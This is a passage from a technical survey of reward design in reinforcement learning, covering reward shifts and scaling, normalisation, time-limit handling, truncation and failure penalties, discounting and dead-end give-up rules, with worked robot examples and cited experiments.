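In a task without an end, adding a constant b to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged and shifts all the correct value estimates by b/(1 − γ), but the learner's starting estimates stay near zero. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, point out that the shift therefore has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. With b = −0.5 and γ = 0.99, starting at 0 is like starting at 50 in the unshifted task. Untried actions look far better than they are, so the agent tries them. A positive constant makes untried actions look worse than familiar ones, so the agent keeps to the familiar ones.

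This also explains why, as Koenig and Simmons prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, changing the initial values can make learning tractable just as penalizing each step does. In a task that ends at the goal, a negative constant is a penalty on each step.

Matignon and colleagues found that an agent's early behaviour depends on how its starting estimate compares with r/(1 − γ). If the estimate is above this threshold, the agent explores systematically. If it is equal, the agent wanders at random, and if it is below, the agent keeps returning to states it has already visited. In a 20-by-20 maze with unreliable moves, agents that started above the threshold found the goal sooner in the first attempts, but later took longer than the others because they were still exploring. Agents that started below it took so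 long that Matignon and colleagues reported no results for them.

Sun and colleagues tested shifts in three settings with neural networks:

- **Learning from a fixed record of past behaviour.** The agent can't try anything new here, so caution about unfamiliar actions is useful. A positive constant improved two existing algorithms, and a negative one made them worse.
- **Controlling simulated walking robots.** Sun and colleagues trained three value networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. This learned faster than TD3, a standard algorithm, in all five environments.
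- **Exploring mazes and a hill-climbing task.** A shift of −0.5 helped a deep version of Q-learning. A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states made the same algorithm worse while the bonus was positive, and better once a subtracted constant kept it negative.

The curiosity result is surprising because the bonus was meant to encourage exploration. Every state is unfamiliar at the start, so the agent gets the bonus everywhere, and it acts like a positive constant added to the reward. Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

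Zhou and colleagues compared Tiered Reward with shaping, which adds a reward for moving from a lower-valued state to a higher-valued one. With discounting, their version of shaping also gave a small positive reward for staying in the same tier. When the agent's value estimates started at zero, it learned far more slowly with shaping than with a plain penalty for each step. Shaping did much better when all estimates started at 100,000, but Tiered Reward still did better than shaping.

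More recent work sets the constant automatically. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm while it ran. Deep Q-learning explored too little, so they shifted its rewards by a constant chosen from the statistics of the rewards it received. With this shift and undiscounted returns, its policies performed as well as ones that researchers had derived from theory. PPO failed to find effective policies on the same problem, even after an extensive search over its settings.

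### When the constant swamps the value network

PPO trains a policy network directly, along with a value network that predicts the return from each state. Because it doesn't pick the action with the highest estimated value, optimism about untried actions can't explain how adding a constant to every reward affects it. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) examined how such a shift affects both networks.

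The agents defended a simulated network of 10 computers and earned a reward when none of them was compromised. The researchers subtracted a constant c between −0.5 and 1.5 from every reward. At first the choice of c strongly affected performance, even though it didn't change which policy was best. Subtracting c shifts the value network's targets by −c/(1 − γ), which produces large errors and large updates. The software limited the combined size of the value and policy updates, so when the value updates grew, the policy updates shrank.

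With separate networks and separate limits, plus some further tuning, most of the effect disappeared. In the simpler version of the task, where the attacker moved first, all 25 runs found the best policy at every value of c. In the harder version, where the order of moves varied, some sensitivity remained. The average score (lower is better) was about 5.0 with c = 1.5 and between 2.0 and 2.7 with the other constants.

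Adding a constant to every reward can also cause trouble in tasks without episodes. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found that such an offset hurt all the deep learning algorithms they tested. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, the method from *Reward Centering* (2024), made the algorithms insensitive to the offset. This method isn't safe for goal-reaching tasks with episodes, because it also shifts every reward by a constant, which Wan and colleagues note changes the underlying problem in such tasks.

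### Multiplying every reward

Multiplying every reward, including the goal reward and any penalties, by the same positive number does not change the best policy. The reward multiplier m can change it because m scales only the environment's own rewards.

This rule does not hold for the many algorithms that add an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness in the policy that keeps the agent exploring. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, multiplies the bonus by a number called the temperature. The policy that maximises the total of reward and bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature). If the temperature is 1 and one of two actions has a Q-value 1 higher than the other, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises this to 99.995%, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 52%.

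To keep the same balance, the designer has to multiply the temperature by the same number. *POISE* (2026) also states this condition for SAC. Sparse rewards create a similar imbalance early in training, when the agent receives only the entropy bonus. In experiments on robot rotations, *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that this bonus pushed SAC towards extreme actions before it had learned anything useful, and some runs failed completely. Dense rewards prevented this by giving the agent a reward from the task to pursue from the start.

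Reward scale also affects a learned value function, because training minimises the squared error of its predictions. Rewards that are 1,000 times larger can produce losses up to a million times larger, while the optimiser's settings stay the same. *POISE* points out that even where a loss scales exactly, training for a limited number of steps need not follow a scaled version of the same path.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measured how much this matters in Catch, a simple game. It compared A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with a version that uses PopArt, which rescales the value network's targets during training. Each score is for 12 runs.

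| All rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

The game and its best policy are the same at all three reward scales, but an algorithm that plays almost perfectly at one scale learns nothing at the other two. PopArt solves this problem for large rewards but doesn't help with tiny ones. An entropy bonus that outweighs the tiny rewards would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

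In *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide a puck to a target. The arm received a penalty of 1 for every step the puck was not at the target, plus extra rewards or penalties at random. The more often extra penalties of 1 occurred, the more they improved the success rate. Extra penalties of 5 helped most when they fell on about half the steps. An extra reward of +1 on more than half the steps largely stopped the robot from learning.

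This agrees with the idea that negative rewards encourage exploration, but it is weak evidence. Vargas and colleagues trained every version with a single random seed. Their algorithm also rewrote about 80% of its training examples as successes with a reward of 0. The extra penalties didn't change those rewards, so they also widened the difference between success and failure.

### Normalising rewards during training

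Most current software tries to remove the problem of scale by normalising. PopArt is an early example for value networks. According to *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), PPO usually divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, but does not subtract the mean. In goal-reaching tasks, subtracting the mean from every reward would again reward the agent for lingering or for ending early.

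The same study tested this division in a simple policy-gradient method. It helped when the value network was updated only 1 or 10 times per round of training, and had no significant effect with 100 updates. On this evidence, reward normalisation mostly makes up for a value network that hasn't trained enough.

Another common method normalises advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's average. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, very large advantages make policy updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish. The software therefore subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation. (For language models, it often does this within a group of answers to the same prompt.)

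Normalising returns can entirely remove the effect of the goal reward's size. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 episodes, only one of them reaches the goal, and the agent gets no other reward. If the software normalises the returns directly, the successful episode gets a value of about 32 and each of the others about −0.03, whether the goal reward is 1 or 40. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that multiplying the rewards by a positive constant doesn't affect standard policy-gradient learning with normalised returns. It proves the same for constant shifts, but the proof assumes that the shift adds the same total to every return, so it doesn't cover episodes of different lengths.

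According to *K-Score* (2026), the running averages used for normalisation become unreliable when the distribution of rewards changes during learning, which happens whenever the policy improves. A sparse goal reward is an extreme case. Before the first success, the statistics reflect only per-step penalties, so the reward for reaching the goal can be far outside the range seen so far. *K-Score* replaces the running averages with a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements.

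Dividing all rewards by the same number also can't fix a poor ratio between the goal reward and the costs. The robot's direct route has a 60% chance of success, so the standard deviation of its return is about 0.49G. With G = 40, a step cost of 1 becomes about 0.05 after normalisation, which a learner can still detect. With G = 10,000, it becomes about 0.0002, and the noise from success and failure will usually hide it.

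## Time limits and truncation penalties

A time limit can change what an agent learns even when running out of time carries no penalty. Most value-learning algorithms, including Q-learning, update a state's value using their estimate of the next state's value, a method called bootstrapping. When the time limit ends an episode, the algorithm must assign a value to the last state.

If the limit is part of the task, as with the parcel that is worthless after noon, the value after it is zero. If the limit is only a training device, such as a way to restart the agent often from different places, the agent could have carried on. The algorithm should then add the estimated value of the state where it stopped:

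- after success, failure or a real deadline, new estimate = reward
- after any other step, including a training timeout, new estimate = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state.

*Gymnasium* gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish ends the task, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. It should drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continues, if the finish is only a cut-off.

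### Why the agent has to see a real deadline

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task with two states. The agent starts in A, where waiting earns nothing. Jumping to B earns 1, but every step in B gives a reward of −1 and there is no way back. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time left can't do this, so its best option is to stay in A.

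The time left also determines how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. With unlimited time and no discounting, staying in the queue always works, while overtaking at every step reaches the exit only about 35% of the time. With nine steps left, staying in the queue succeeds 0.2% of the time and overtaking at every step succeeds 13% of the time. PPO learned to adapt its strategy when it could observe the time left. Otherwise, it settled on a fixed strategy that depended on the random seed.

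Pardo and colleagues also included the remaining time in the agent's observations in 19 simulated control tasks, which improved PPO's results on several of them. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This gained it extra distance, and the fall came too late to reduce its reward. That policy is useless if the robot has to keep hopping after the limit.

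### What happens when the learner confuses the two

Pardo and colleagues show the error on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and one worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and episodes last at most three steps. An agent four moves from the larger goal and more than three from the smaller one can't reach either within an episode. If the deadline is real, the agent should stay put, and its cell is worth 0. If the limit is only for training, the cell is worth about 45.

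An agent that doesn't observe the time left and treats every timeout as a terminal state values this cell at about 12. It ignores the value of the next cell in a third of its updates and includes it in the rest, so the resulting average is wrong for both versions of the task. In the experiment, this agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that observed the time left learned to stay put when both goals were out of reach, and one that bootstrapped at timeouts learned to go for the most rewarding goal.

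Bootstrapping at timeouts also greatly improved performance in harder tasks. With it, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In a task where the agent pushed a cube to one target after another, bootstrapping greatly increased the number of targets reached in 1,000-step tests, although training episodes lasted only 50 steps.

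The confusion also harms algorithms that learn repeatedly from stored experience. As an agent's behaviour changes, it times out in different places and at different rates, so stored timeouts become misleading. In a maze with a limit of 200 steps, Q-learning quickly got worse as its store of experience grew. Bootstrapping at timeouts removed almost all of this effect.

This mistake was common in practice. When the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on deep Q-learning in July 2022, only one handled timeouts correctly. The foundation considered a cleverer version of the old "done" signal that would also record the reason for an ending. It rejected the idea because old code would have kept running with the error in place. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* now tells users to replace

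reward + (1 − done) × γ × next value

with

reward + (1 − terminated) × γ × next value.

Here "done" and "terminated" equal 1 when true and 0 otherwise. Newer libraries also have to keep the last observation of each episode, because many environments restart automatically and return the first observation of the next episode instead. *Jaxnasium* (2026) stores the last observation separately so that the learner can bootstrap from the right state.

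Timeouts can also distort the evaluation of trained policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that drop an object, pick it up and try again until time runs out. An evaluation underrates their policies if it counts every timeout as proof that the robot would never have finished. The paper's method estimates values from successful episodes, then applies them to similar states in the episodes that timed out. It reduced the bias in two simulated tasks and in a cloth-folding task with human demonstrations. It can't help with timed-out episodes that don't resemble any successful one.

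### How ending an episode can act as a hidden penalty

When a learner treats a time-limit cutoff as a true ending, it leaves out every reward that would have followed. This acts as a penalty if those rewards are positive and as a bonus if they are negative. For example, if an agent stands still and receives a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.99, the correct value is −100. If the agent can't observe the elapsed time and the learner treats a 100-step limit as an ending, the estimate settles at about −50, which makes standing still look about half as bad as it is.

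*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives an example of the opposite effect. Its method improves an existing policy while an expert watches and stops the episode when something looks wrong. In one test on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task, the researchers set the penalty for a stop to zero, so the policy should not have changed. When the learner treated stops as endings, the policy changed to avoid them and its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore treat a stop as a truncation and include the value of the next state.

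*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) describes a similar problem in a model car that learns to race on a real track. After most collisions, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall and driving resumes within seconds. Treating the collision as terminal discards all the reward the car could have earned afterwards, in addition to applying the designer's chosen penalty. Suppose γ = 0.99 and driving after recovery is worth 50. If recovery takes 60 steps, or three seconds on this car, the delay should reduce that value by about 23. The usual update removes all 50. The error is larger when recovery is faster, because the discarded rewards would have arrived sooner.

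ReBound discounts the rewards after a collision by the actual recovery time, so a collision lowers the return through the designer's penalty and the time lost. Honda and colleagues found that ReBound learned to drive faster than the usual updates did, both in simulation and on a real car. A policy can therefore become too cautious about collisions even if the designer hasn't raised the failure penalty.

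Wan and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated walking robots and in other tasks. They compared ordinary episodic training with training in which the task continues after a reset. When they scored both kinds of policy on the continuing task, the policies trained on that task earned more reward, even though they were reset more often.

### Putting a price on not finishing

A truncation penalty T lowers the agent's return if it waits until the time limit, which matters when a task has no step cost or when the agent can collect small rewards by lingering.

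In the robot example, waiting until the limit now gives −T. With G = 40 and F = 0, the direct route still gives 14, so waiting was already worse than setting off at T = 0, and the penalty widens the gap without changing the best choice. The table compares T = 0 with T = 10, the amount Lexpop uses in Avoid, and includes the option of stepping straight into the pit.

| G | T | Wait | Direct route | Careful route | Step into the pit | Best choice |
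|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 | −1 | Direct route |
| 40 | 10 | −10 | 14 | 2 | −1 | Direct route |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −22 | −1 | Wait |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | −4 | −22 | −1 | Step into the pit |

In general, an attempt with cost C and success probability p is better than waiting when

T > C − G × p.

At G = 10, this threshold is 4 for the direct route. But any T above 1 makes the pit better than waiting, and the pit is also better than the direct route. The direct route is better than the pit only if G exceeds 15, so without a goal reward that large, no truncation penalty can make the robot set off for the target. If the goal reward is too small, adding a truncation penalty can make an agent that would have waited fail deliberately instead.

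Discounting weakens a truncation penalty: with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, a penalty of 10 is worth only about 3.7 at the start of the episode. The penalty also makes the time limit part of the task, because the reward depends on elapsed time. An agent that can't observe the time left can't predict when the penalty will arrive, because states look the same to it whether or not time is about to run out.

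### When a truncation penalty does harm

A truncation penalty can't encourage the agent to finish if finishing in time is impossible. Suppose the robot's limit is five moves. Both routes are longer than that, so every policy that avoids the pit incurs the truncation penalty T. Setting off also incurs the step penalty for up to five moves, and entering the pit is the best choice whenever T exceeds 1. The designer may not notice this problem if starting positions are random and only some leave enough time to finish.

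The penalty for a timeout can also be larger than the penalty for a quick failure. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) trains a simulated self-driving car with a penalty of 10 for taking too long to make progress and a collision penalty of 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second. A collision at 2 metres per second therefore carries a penalty of 3, and the collision penalty exceeds the timeout penalty only above 9 metres per second, or about 32 kilometres per hour. If these were the only rewards, a car stuck behind an obstacle would do better by driving slowly into it than by waiting. Whether a trained car would do this depends on its other rewards, including one for progress along the route.

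Even a substantial truncation penalty may fail to discourage waiting if the agent earns enough while it waits. In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to find a position from which it could see a given object. The robot earned 10 for success and lost 10 for a collision or a timeout after 100 steps. It also earned up to 0.2 per step for facing towards the object, even when a wall blocked its view.

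During training, the robot often turned back and forth on the spot until time ran out, because facing the object can earn 20 over 100 steps, twice the timeout penalty of 10. Even with the final design's penalty of 0.05 per step, an episode that times out could still total 20 − 5 − 10 = 5.

Kuhlmann and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting 0.5 from the reward at each step when the robot had barely moved over the previous three. Standing still then gave at best −0.35 per step instead of 0.15. A timeout penalty above 15 would also have made the total reward for standing still negative, but the robot would have had to learn this from a penalty up to 100 steps away, and its observations didn't include the time left. The movement penalty came within a few steps of the robot standing still.

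The final policy found a view of the object in 81.49% of test episodes when any collision counted as failure. A leading navigation policy succeeded in 19.61%, but its training had allowed it to bump into walls and slide along them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether 10 was the right penalty for a timeout.

### Treating a timeout as lost time

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a timeout that moves the agent without ending the episode. They compare three ways of specifying Reacher, a task in which a simulated two-joint arm has to move its fingertip to a target and stay there.

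| Specification | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact reward | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target almost at rest |

If the minimum-time agent reaches its time limit, the arm moves to a new starting position but the target stays the same. The agent also pays for the time the reset takes. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and each reset costs 20. An agent that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of

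−3 × (100 + 20) − 25 = −385.

The agent therefore can't escape the step cost by letting the clock run out.

Vasan and colleagues used SAC to train 30 agents on each specification, for an easy version of the task with a large target and a hard version with a small one. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, and minimum-time agents learned more slowly and less consistently. But when the researchers tested the final policies on 500 episodes, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the guiding-reward policies in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

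Even when scored by the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies matched the policies trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one. A likely reason is that arriving 20 steps late hardly matters when an agent can then collect a reward of 1 for hundreds of steps, whereas taking twice as long under the minimum-time reward doubles the total penalty. The policies trained with the other two rewards did poorly on the minimum-time task, partly because they had trouble stopping at the target, which only that task required.

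### Choosing the time limit

In the minimum-time task, the time limit affects how often an untrained agent reaches the goal. A short limit may restart the agent before it arrives, while a long one may leave it stuck somewhere useless. Vasan and colleagues ran random policies for 20,000 steps under different limits and counted how often the policies reached the goal. Limits that produced more successes also led to better learning, so the researchers recommend tuning the limit like any other training setting.

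They argue that this is safe because the episode lasts until the agent reaches the goal, whatever the time limit. This is exactly true only if resets don't reduce the return. In the example above, a limit of 50 would lead to six resets instead of three over the same 325 steps, and the return would fall from −385 to −445.

For real robots, they aimed for at least 10 successes in 20,000 random steps, which takes about half an hour or less to check. They then trained four robots from camera images, with five runs each.

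| Robot and task | Time limit | Successes in 20,000 random steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, approach a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 seconds | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm, reach a red target on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create wheeled robot, reach a green note | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector wheeled robot, find its charger | 30 seconds | 11 | 160,000 |

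All four robots learned their tasks. Vasan and colleagues report that this took two to three hours, although the full runs on the slower Vector robot used 4.4 hours of experience. On the two robot arms, minimum-time policies were slightly faster and stayed on the target longer than policies trained with a guiding reward.

These trials show that a reward of −1 per step can work on real robots when random behaviour succeeds often enough. They are a weaker test of the 10-success threshold, because three of the four robots used only one time limit, chosen because it met the threshold. Their results can't show what would have happened below it.

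### Restarting at random

An agent can also be restarted at random times instead of at a fixed time limit. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) returned agents to the start with a small fixed probability at every step. The agents kept what they had learned, and the reset itself triggered no value update. In the grid tasks, resetting changed which states the agent visited during training but did not change the best policy.

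On a 120-by-120 grid with a reward only at the goal, moderate reset rates sped up Q-learning across 2,048 random seeds. Resets also helped an agent that moved at random without learning find the goal sooner, but the learning agent gained more. Resets cut off long detours, so the paths that reached the goal were shorter, and information about the goal's value spread back to the start after fewer successes. On a grid half as wide, resets slowed both agents.

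Resetting at fixed intervals, as an ordinary time limit does, gave a larger speed-up than random resets at the best setting but worked over a narrower range of reset rates. Random resets are therefore safer for a designer who doesn't know how long an attempt should take.

A second grid had a cliff, occasional gusts of wind, and a penalty of 100 for falling. Resets sped up learning without changing the best route. Lowering the discount factor barely sped up learning, and it changed the best route to a longer path further from the cliff.

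Wan and colleagues found that occasional random resets also helped deep learning algorithms in simulated robot tasks that otherwise never restart. When the task was to stand up from the floor, one agent without resets spent a long time stuck in a few poor positions. They also varied the penalty for resets in tasks where the robot restarts after a fall. A larger penalty led to fewer resets and sometimes to more reward overall, so the best penalty for training may be larger than the actual loss from a reset.

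Resets help less when the agent can already find the goal or gets useful feedback at every step. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn tested deep Q-learning on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In a version with a deeper valley and a reward only at the top, moderate reset rates helped, while very frequent resets stopped the car from building up speed. When a penalty of 1 per step replaced that reward, resets made little difference, and the highest rates slightly hurt. In the ordinary valley, resets didn't help with either reward.

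## When a failure penalty makes inaction the best policy

An agent can lose less to a failure penalty F by attempting the goal more carefully or by no longer attempting it. Which option gives the higher return depends on F, the goal reward G, and the reward for doing nothing.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that moves are free, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and an agent that doesn't try gets 0. The attempt earns G with probability p and otherwise loses F, so it is worth making only if

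pG − (1 − p)F > 0, which means p > F/(G + F).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, now including a failure penalty. Knox and colleagues compare staying put with a gamble, relying on the continuity axiom of utility theory. Under this axiom, for any bad, middling and good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good one is worth the same as the middling one.

The break-even probability of success depends only on the ratio of F to G. It is 50% when the penalty equals the goal reward and 90% when the penalty is nine times as large. A penalty of 100 is therefore mild if the goal reward is 1,000, since the break-even probability is 9%, but prohibitive if the goal reward is 1, since it is then 99%.

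An agent that declines an attempt when its chance of success is below the break-even probability is following its rewards correctly. Declining may even be sensible, since people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, as Knox and colleagues point out. It is a design fault only if the designer would have wanted the attempt. A designer who wants the agent to try whenever its chance of success is above q should keep F below G × q/(1 − q). For q = 0.6, that limit is 1.5 times the goal reward.

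If the attempt also costs C in moves, the condition becomes

p > (F + C)/(G + F),

and the largest penalty at which the attempt is still worth making is (pG − C)/(1 − p). Each extra unit of cost lowers this limit by 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 for an attempt that succeeds 60% of the time and 5 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. A safe but expensive route can therefore stop being worthwhile at a smaller penalty than a risky, cheap one.

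### The robot under a rising penalty

In the robot example, the average return is now 0.6G − 0.4F − 10 for the direct route and 0.8G − 0.2F − 30 for the careful route, and it is still 0 for waiting.

| G | F | Wait | Direct route | Careful route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 | Direct route |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 6 | −2 | Direct route |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | −6 | −8 | Wait |
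| 40 | 100 | 0 | −26 | −18 | Wait |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 18 | Direct route |
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 6 | 8 | Careful route |
| 60 | 100 | 0 | −14 | −2 | Wait |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 110 | Careful route |
| 200 | 700 | 0 | −170 | −10 | Wait |

With G = 40, the robot takes the direct route until F reaches 35 and then waits, so its chance of reaching the target drops from 60% to 0. It never takes the careful route, which beats the direct route only when F exceeds 60 but is worse than waiting whenever F exceeds 10.

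With G = 200, the robot takes the careful route even without a failure penalty, and keeps taking it until the penalty F reaches 650. A penalty of 100, which makes the robot stay put when G = 40, therefore doesn't change its behavior here.

The penalty improves the robot's behaviour only at goal rewards in between. With G = 60, a penalty between 40 and 90 moves the robot from the direct route to the careful one and raises its chance of arrival from 60% to 80%. In general, the careful route is the best choice when

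100 − G < F < 4G − 150.

The careful route is better than the direct one only if the penalty is above the lower limit, and better than waiting only if the penalty is below the upper limit. A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if G is above 50. At G = F = 50, all three choices are worth 0.

In this example, therefore, Hudák and colleagues' warning that failure penalties make policies too conservative holds only for some values of the goal reward G. If an agent stops trying after the designer adds a penalty, the designer can remove the penalty or raise G. With F = 100, the robot takes the careful route once G exceeds 62.5.

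### When a failure penalty acts as a larger goal reward

So far the robot could wait for free. Suppose instead that every episode that misses the goal costs F, whether the robot falls into the pit or runs out of time. Before move costs, the average return is

pG − (1 − p)F = p(G + F) − F.

The final F is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The penalty has the same effect as adding F to the goal reward.

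With G = 40 and F = T = 100, waiting gives −100, the direct route −26 and the careful route −18. Each return is 100 lower than it would be with a goal reward of 140 and no penalties. The careful route is best because 140 is above 100, the goal reward at which it becomes better than the direct route. Now that waiting is penalized as much as failure, the same failure penalty makes the robot choose its most reliable route instead of staying at the start.

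Penalizing both failure and truncation also prevents the deliberate failures that a truncation penalty alone can cause. With G = 10 and T = 10, the robot's best choice was to step into the pit. Adding F = 10 makes the pit worth −11, waiting −10 and the direct route −8, so the robot takes the direct route.

An overly cautious policy reaches the goal less often than it could because it avoids attempts that might fail. A failure penalty can make such a policy optimal only if the agent has an outcome other than success or failure that gives a higher return than failing. For example, a self-driving car can stay parked until the time limit. An aircraft already in the air has no such option, because it has to land before its fuel runs out. A larger penalty for crashing can change where and how the aircraft lands, but can't make it avoid landing.

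The third outcome doesn't have to cost as much as failure to prevent timidity. With a truncation penalty T, an attempt is better than waiting when

p > (F − T + C)/(G + F).

At G = 40 and F = 100, the careful route gives −18, so any T above 18 makes the robot set off. A step cost that also applies while the robot waits has the same effect. If the robot loses 1 per step while waiting, up to a limit of 100 steps, then at G = 40 it takes the direct route until F reaches 60 and the careful route until F reaches 510.

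### How discounting changes the comparison

A discounted penalty counts for less the later it comes, so the timing of failure also matters. If success would come after a steps and failure after b steps, the condition for an attempt with free moves becomes

p/(1 − p) > γ^(b − a) × F/G.

Discounting doesn't affect the break-even probability when success and failure would come at the same time. If failure would come later than success, discounting lowers the break-even probability, so the agent accepts more risk. If failure would come sooner, discounting raises it and makes the agent more cautious. With G = F and γ = 0.99, for example, the break-even probability would be 50% without discounting. It falls to 29% if the goal is 10 steps away and failure would come after 100, and rises to 57% if the goal is 30 steps away and failure would come after three.

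It also breaks the equivalence between a penalty and a larger goal reward, because a timeout usually comes later than a fall. With G = 40, F = T = 100, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, waiting gives about −37, the direct route −24 and the careful route −17, so the careful route is best. If the designer extends the limit to 500 steps and changes nothing else, the truncation penalty discounted to the start is only 0.7, and waiting becomes the best policy. The switch happens at a limit of about 175 steps.

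In tasks where a trapped agent continues to receive a penalty for each step, the discount factor determines the total penalty for failure. A penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Freire and Delgado prove that for any fixed discount factor, there is a task in which the less reliable policy scores better. Their construction has one action that always reaches the goal and another that has a smaller penalty but sometimes leads to a trap. For example, if the safe action has a penalty of 20, the risky one might have a penalty of 1, reach the goal 90% of the time and otherwise leave the agent with a penalty of 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the risky action has an average total penalty of 10.9 and is the better choice. At γ = 0.999, its average is 100.9, so the safe action is better.

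### Dead ends and the give-up rule

The theory of dead ends by Kolobov and colleagues starts from the same difficulty in tasks without discounting. It concerns planning, in which a program computes a policy from the task's known probabilities. In the standard planning model, some policy must reach the goal with certainty from every state. If every policy risks ending in a dead end, where each step adds to the cost forever, then all policies have an infinite average cost and the planner can't rank them.

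Koenig and Liu showed that if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the start state, the step cost alone makes such a policy the best one. If no policy is certain to reach the goal, the simplest fix is to give the agent a finite penalty D when it enters a dead end, and then stop the episode.

Kolobov and colleagues found two problems with this repair. The planner doesn't know in advance which states are dead ends. And a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may cost more than a dead end. In their example, a state has a single action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε(D + 1). The average cost from that state is

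ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the action's cost is 10.1 and the state's cost is 100.1, slightly more than the cost of already being in a dead end.

They add that raising D doesn't resolve the paradox, because the state's cost always exceeds D by ε. That is true only because the action's cost in their example rises with D. If the action's cost is fixed at 10.1, any D above 101 makes the state's cost lower than a dead end's. But for any D a designer picks, some other task will contain a state like this one.

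Their solution is to let the agent give up. Whenever the expected cost of continuing is D or more, the agent pays D and the episode stops. If J(s) is the lowest average cost from state s, then

J(s) = min{D, lowest over actions of [cost of the action + average J of the next state]}.

This is equivalent to adding an action to every state that ends the task at a cost of D. Every task then has a policy that is certain to finish, so the standard planning algorithms work again. No state can cost more than a dead end, and the planner doesn't need a list of dead ends because their costs converge to D during planning.

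In the robot example, D replaces G + F in the previous calculation. At D = 140, the expected total penalty is 140 for giving up, 10 + 0.4 × 140 = 66 for the direct route and 30 + 0.2 × 140 = 58 for the careful route. Subtracting each from 40 gives −100, −26 and −18, the same returns as with G = 40 and F = T = 100. When D is below the earlier threshold of about 17, the robot still gives up at the start, but the penalty for falling into the pit is not the reason, since it is no larger than the penalty for giving up.

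The rule also applies partway through a trip. Suppose the robot is 20 moves from the target when it finds that conditions have worsened. With D = 140, it should continue if its remaining chance of success is above 20/140, or 14%. A robot with G = 40, F = 100 and the option to stop without penalty should continue only if that chance is above 120/140, or 86%. If the chance is between 14% and 86%, the first robot continues and the second stops on the same ground with the same pit, solely because the second can stop without penalty.

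In *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Pereira and de Barros (2026) apply the finite penalty to learning in an algorithm called Finite-Penalty Q-learning. This algorithm and another of theirs reliably reached the goal on grid navigation and symbolic planning problems, and significantly outperformed standard discounted methods.

### When no price is high enough

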